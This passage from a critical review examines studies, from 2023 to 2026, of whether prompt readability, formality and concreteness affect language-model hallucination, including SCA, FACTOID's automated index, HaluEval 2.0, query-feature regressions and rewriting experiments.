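Paraphrasing alone made little difference for people but a larger one for numbers and times. Contradiction scores also fell, from 0.89 to 0.36 for numbers and from 0.54 to 0.26 for people. These are large changes, but the units are unclear. The support, contradiction and neutral scores for people with the original prompt add up to 1.95, so a support score of 0.63 does not mean the evidence supported 63% of the sentences.

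The choice of measure is a more serious problem. In the same month, the group itself argued in *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection* (FACTOID; Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2024) that ordinary textual entailment is inadequate for detecting hallucinations. In their example, an ordinary entailment system counts the passage with Obama as president during the war in Ukraine as supported. SCA is supposed to reduce this kind of error, such as wrong names and dates. The direction of the SCA results may still be right if the entailment model makes the same mistakes with every prompt. But the evidence sentences also depend on the prompt, and if the group searched for the paraphrase instead of the original, a higher score could partly reflect better search results.

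For the two right-hand columns, the group changed the prompt and also trained the models further. LoRA is a widely used method that trains a small number of added parameters. In "reverse proxy tuning", the group's own method, a small model first learns a task and then helps to train the last layer of the larger one. The paper names one question-answering dataset for this training in the text and another in a diagram. It also does not include a comparison with models that received the same training without pauses, so the rise from 0.65 to 0.86 for people could come from the pauses, the training or both.

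### The Boston Tea Party question again

The worked example is again about the ships in Boston Harbor. The original prompt is a question about which individuals "possessed the ships that were associated with the Boston Tea Party". None of the paraphrases contains part of the answer, a clear improvement on the 2023 example. The paper marks two of the five paraphrases as correct, apparently because they led to a correct answer, and the method selects the first of these two.

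| Version | Readability | Formality | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.46 | 51.5 | 3.27 |
| "Who were the owners of the ships..." (chosen) | 58.41 | 53.5 | 2.97 |
| "Who owned which ships were associated..." | 53.65 | 54.0 | 3.51 |

One successful paraphrase is less concrete than the original and the other is more concrete. The original did badly even though its concreteness score is within the recommended range of 2.2 to 3.3, and the second paraphrase did well with a score outside that range. Formality barely changes on the printed figures. With percentages, it would be about 62 for the original and 67 for the chosen paraphrase, both in the mid band. The clearest change is in readability, the score the group considers least informative.

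A single question can't show which feature matters, and neither can the full results, which compare the original prompts with whatever versions the method chose but don't report how the three scores changed. The rewriting may also have helped in a way that none of the scores measures, such as by replacing "possessed" with the more usual word for having a ship.

The group had most of what it needed for a better test. Five paraphrases for each of 2,500 tweets gave it up to 15,000 prompts, including the originals. It could have scored each prompt and checked whether the more formal or concrete versions of each tweet led to fewer hallucinations than the other versions.

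### The automated index and later work

The FACTOID paper also offers a tool that could have helped with such a test. Rawte and colleagues trained a detector to judge whether evidence supports a passage, mark the words that are wrong and identify the type of error. They used it to calculate an automated version of the HVI for fifteen models, based on 2,500 prompts from HILT:

$$\mathrm{HVI}_{auto} = \frac{100}{U}\left[\delta_{BN}H_{BN} + \delta_{TI}H_{TI} + \delta_{IF}H_{IF} + \delta_{P}H_{P}\right]$$

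$U$ is the number of sentences, and the $H$ terms are the numbers of hallucinations involving numbers, times, people and places. (The printed formula also has a summation sign that would inflate the result if taken literally, as in the original HVI.) With every $\delta$ set to 1, a model that hallucinates in 40 of 100 sentences scores 40. More errors always mean a higher score at this stage, which removes the main fault in the original formula. But the new index no longer distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, so it doesn't show which errors are riskier.

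As with the original index, the group then adjusts the $\delta$ terms by rank and rescales the results, so adding a model to the comparison can change another model's score even if that model's output stays the same. This is awkward for an index that the group hoped would work as a uniform score for present and future models. The detector's performance is also only 66% on errors about time, its hardest category.

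Rawte and colleagues conclude from the index that larger models without reinforcement learning from human feedback are prone to hallucinate, and that errors about time and invented people both increase with model size. The paper uses the index to compare models, not prompts. Rawte and colleagues published a version of FACTOID at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in May 2025.

In Rawte's doctoral research, finished the same year, SCA is the part that aims to prevent hallucinations. By then, Rawte claimed that the main benefit of the paraphrasing was fewer errors about numbers and times, the two categories in which it had raised the support scores most.

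## Tests by other researchers, 2024 to 2026

Four months after the prompt study, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the same three features in *The Dawn After the Dark*. They found that ChatGPT hallucinated less on questions that people rated as easier to read, more formal and more specific. But when they had ChatGPT rewrite the questions, hallucination did not clearly fall. Later studies with larger samples have also found that changing a feature associated with hallucination does not necessarily reduce it.

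### Ratings of questions

Li and colleagues used HaluEval 2.0, their own set of 8,770 questions about biomedicine, finance, science, education and general knowledge. To make the set hard, they kept only questions to which ChatGPT gave noticeably different answers on three attempts. People rated each question on each feature from 1 ("very terrible") to 5 ("very satisfying"). GPT-4 then split ChatGPT's answers into separate factual statements and judged which were false. In a check on 1,000 questions, its judgments matched human labels 91.5% to 94.7% of the time, depending on the domain.

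The result agrees with the 2023 findings and is clearer on readability, but it isn't quite a replication. Li and colleagues define formality as appropriate tone and professionalism, which is closer to "surface" formality than to the "deep" formality that the 2023 formula measures. People who liked a question may also have rated it highly on every measure, especially on a scale that runs from terrible to satisfying.

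Li and colleagues note that few or no questions received certain scores, such as 2 for formality in biomedicine, and that this makes the hallucination rate at those scores look low. They don't report how many questions received each score.

Another of their experiments shows that the subject of a question affects how much models hallucinate. They asked for introductions to 1,000 subjects, from common to rare, using stock phrases such as "please offer an introduction to". ChatGPT and Llama 2 hallucinated least on the most common subjects, even though the wording hardly varied. If people also write clearer questions about common subjects, clearer questions would be associated with fewer hallucinations even if clarity had no effect.

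### Rewriting the same questions

The rewriting experiment avoids this problem because the subject stays the same. ChatGPT "refined" about 200 questions in each domain, and two models answered both versions. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination:

| Domain | ChatGPT, original | ChatGPT, refined | Llama 2 7B, original | Llama 2 7B, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
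| Biomedicine | 48.75 | 50.76 | 69.12 | 74.87 |
| Finance | 46.84 | 44.16 | 69.41 | 68.02 |
| Science | 24.14 | 25.25 | 49.25 | 44.00 |
| Education | 53.44 | 53.19 | 71.52 | 72.83 |
| General knowledge | 59.77 | 64.36 | 77.35 | 81.92 |

The rate rose in six of the ten comparisons and fell in four. The differences are too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting usually makes hallucination worse. With 200 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Changing only the method for picking each next word lowered ChatGPT's rate in education from 53.44% to 47.19% and raised Llama 2's in biomedicine from 69.12% to 79.70%.

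The safer conclusion is that refining the questions brought no large general benefit. Li and colleagues don't report whether the refined questions were more readable, formal or concrete, so their study doesn't test the three features directly. Still, a refined question would probably be at least as readable and formal as the original, and the ratings would then predict an improvement. Both models are now old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

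In the same experiment, when Li and colleagues added examples written by ChatGPT to the prompt, the share of ChatGPT's general-knowledge responses with a hallucination fell from 59.77% to 29.17%. But the average share of false statements within each response stayed at about 18%. The responses probably contained fewer statements, which left fewer chances for error. Without figures for answer length, Rawte and colleagues could not have told from their 2023 error counts whether a prompt made statements more accurate or only reduced their number.

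### Features of 369,837 queries

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for correlations on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o label 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets for 17 features, such as whether a query contains rare words. GPT-4o also answered six paraphrases of each query, which reduces the influence of any one wording. They classed a query as "safe" if none of the six answers contained a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

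Watson and colleagues scored each answer by combining a language model's verdict (weighted 0.6) with two measures of how closely the text matched the reference answer (weighted 0.3 and 0.1). The two text measures add up to at most 0.4, which is below the cutoff of 0.5, so the model's verdict alone decides whether an answer counts as hallucinated.

They then used ordinal regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a riskier category when the other features are held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If 20% of queries without a feature are risky, an odds ratio of 2.38 means about 37% of otherwise similar queries with the feature are risky.

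| Feature | Meaning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | Missing details, or several possible readings | 2.38 |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 |
| Excessive details | Details that don't affect the answer | 1.28 |
| Anaphora | Words like "he" or "this" that refer to something outside the query | 1.24 |
| Rare words | Technical or uncommon vocabulary | 1.10 |
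| Answerability | The query has an answer that one can check | 0.33 |

Of the prompt features that Watson and colleagues label, lack of specificity is the closest to what the 2023 study meant by concreteness, though not to its concreteness score. They label "Tell me about Tesla" as unspecific because it could concern the company, its cars or its stock. Clause complexity and rare words resemble the 2023 study's other feature, readability.

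None of the 17 features measures formality. Anaphora comes closest, because pronouns lower Heylighen and Dewaele's formality score. The results therefore give some support to the idea behind "deep" formality, but none to using a formal tone. Answerability has the strongest association, but it has little to do with style, since a question about whether a stock will crash next month has no checkable answer however it is worded.

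The odds ratios also combine different kinds of task. Longer queries and queries with more clauses had lower risk overall, which seems to contradict the result for clause complexity. The lower risk is probably because some queries include a passage to take the answer from, which counts toward their length. Of the queries with a passage, 8% were risky, compared with about 45% of open-ended questions. Among open-ended questions, risk rose with length.

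A second analysis handles this better by weighting the data so that queries with and without a feature are similar in their other features and come from a similar mix of datasets. In this analysis, lack of specificity raised the share of risky queries by about 21 percentage points, clause complexity by about 10 and rare words by only 1.5. Watson and colleagues still describe the evidence as "at best, quasi-causal". They give no estimate for answerability because too few comparable queries lacked it and changing it would change the question's meaning. They also note that they tested only English queries and one class of models, and that a language model supplied many of the labels.

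Watson and colleagues were surprised that several features known to confuse people, including rare words, superlatives and negation, had little association with hallucination. This fits poorly with the assumption behind SCA that wording people find hard to follow is also hard for models. But complex clauses, which also confuse people, had one of the strongest associations, and negation had an odds ratio of 1.36, higher than the ratio for excessive details.

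### Rewriting tests with GPT-4o

If vague and complicated questions cause hallucinations, rewriting them should help. Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *No One Size Fits All*, tested this with largely the same team and datasets. GPT-4o rewrote the questions in one of five ways before answering them. The table gives the average accuracy across 16 test settings:

| Rewrite | Instruction | Accuracy |
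|---|---|---|
| None | Keep the original | 68.1% |
| Paraphrase | Use different words with the same meaning | 68.2% |
| Simplify | Remove nested clauses and complex syntax | 68.2% |
| Disambiguate | Replace vague references with explicit ones | 66.1% |
| Clarify terms | Define technical words | 65.8% |
| Expand | Add relevant names and attributes | 61.9% |

The result for simplifying is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 16% of the queries in the correlational study had complex clauses. If simplifying those queries had lowered their risk by 10 points, the average risk over all queries would have fallen by less than 2 points.

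The results for disambiguating and expanding questions are harder to reconcile with the correlations, which suggested that more specific questions would do better on average. Accuracy fell by 2 points with one method and 6 with the other. One reason may be that a model can't supply information that the question lacks. If someone asks about "the election" without giving a year, the model has to guess which one. A person who knows what they mean can add the right year, so these results don't show that people should avoid being specific. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o had seen the original benchmark questions in training, and Cho and colleagues found signs that this favoured leaving the wording unchanged.

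They argue that the best rewrite depends on the question, and they trained a system to choose one using the same 17 features. It reached 76.6%, but a simpler system that didn't use the features reached 75.6%. Always using the best single option in each test setting would give only 69.0%, and a system that doesn't use the question should not beat that figure on average if the questions come in random order. Some other difference in the testing probably accounts for part of the gain, so the 76.6% is not good evidence that matching rewrites to questions works.

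### Informal and polite questions

Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of formality in *Out of Style*. They set out to extend the prompt study and worked mainly with retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model along with the question. GPT-4o-mini rewrote questions from four datasets to make them less formal, less readable or more polite. For each kind of change, it rewrote 5,000 questions per dataset in three ways. People checked 250 of the rewritten questions and found that about 95% still had the same answer.

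Nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families then answered them. The table shows the average relative fall in correct answers:

| Dataset | Less formal | Less readable | More polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 11.9% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Natural Questions | 10.5% | 15.2% | 4.7% |
| MS MARCO | 19.4% | 14.5% | 9.8% |
| EntityQuestions | 7.3% | 17.1% | 4.1% |

This gives only weak support to the 2023 finding on formality. When the models answered without searching for documents, as in the prompt study, making the questions less formal made hardly any difference. Less formal wording was harmful mostly because it affected the search, which adds to the concern that better search results explain part of SCA's gains.

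Part of the drop in accuracy also came from the scoring, which required the exact text of the correct answer. For one large Qwen model on MS MARCO, informal wording reduced accuracy by 20.7% on this measure, but by only 4.1% when another language model judged the answers.

The informal versions were also longer than the originals, by about 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. For example, "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" Cao and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the results, because translating questions into Afrikaans and back made them slightly shorter and still did more harm. That shows that changes other than added length can hurt, but it doesn't separate the effect of casual wording from the effect of the extra chatter.

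Politeness, which the 2023 study counted as part of formality, made the answers slightly worse. Like the formality figures, these count refusals as wrong answers, so they don't measure hallucination alone.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a smaller test, which put 70 questions to a drug-discovery system in versions ranging from very formal to very informal. The most formal versions scored worst on every measure. But nine questions had failed for unrelated reasons, such as a content filter, and these failures were unevenly spread across the versions. Excluding them removed the apparent effect of formality, leaving three of the four measures at their maximum at every level and the fourth with no consistent pattern. With only 9 to 15 questions per level, the test could have missed a modest effect.

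That study dates from August 2026, and the other rewriting experiments here used models from 2024 or earlier. None of them tests formality on the leading models of late 2026.

### Answers that change with the wording

An older study, *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023), gives another reason to doubt that one style works best everywhere. The researchers wrote 550 prompts by hand, varying features such as tense and choice of synonym, and tested five models on tasks like judging whether a film review is positive. Changing "must" to "might" lowered one model's accuracy on a set of reviews from 83% to 66%, while another model scored about 92% or 93% with either word. Prompt length, word frequency and ambiguity had no consistent relationship with accuracy, and rare synonyms sometimes did better than common ones. The prompts were instructions for sorting text rather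 than requests for facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

Even when wording makes no difference on average, it can change the answer to a particular question. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice tests. Their measure, called ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers:

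$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j}\, \mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

Here $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $k$ with prompt version $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if two answers differ and 0 if they match. The models generated answers without random sampling, so any change came from the prompt.

Ganesh and colleagues tested models on Med-HALT, a medical test, changing only the order of the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% with every order, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, but its answers changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answers changed on only 31%. Because only the order varied, these results are not evidence about style. Ganesh and colleagues did paraphrase the prompts for Wiki-FACTOR, a test based on Wikipedia, and 37% to 47% of the larger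 models' answers changed. They did not check that every paraphrase kept its meaning, so changes in meaning may have raised these figures.

The formula counts switches from one wrong answer to another as well as switches between right and wrong. An earlier version of the work, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* (2025), describes these changes as switches between right and wrong.

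This instability is a problem for any study that uses only one wording of each item. If a model answers a question wrongly and then answers a more formal version correctly, the formality may have helped, or almost any rewording might have done the same. The Boston Tea Party examples don't show which. In the main 2023 data, chance effects of wording would largely average out in the middle formality band, but much less in the nearly empty low band. A better test would use several formal and several informal versions of each prompt and compare the averages.
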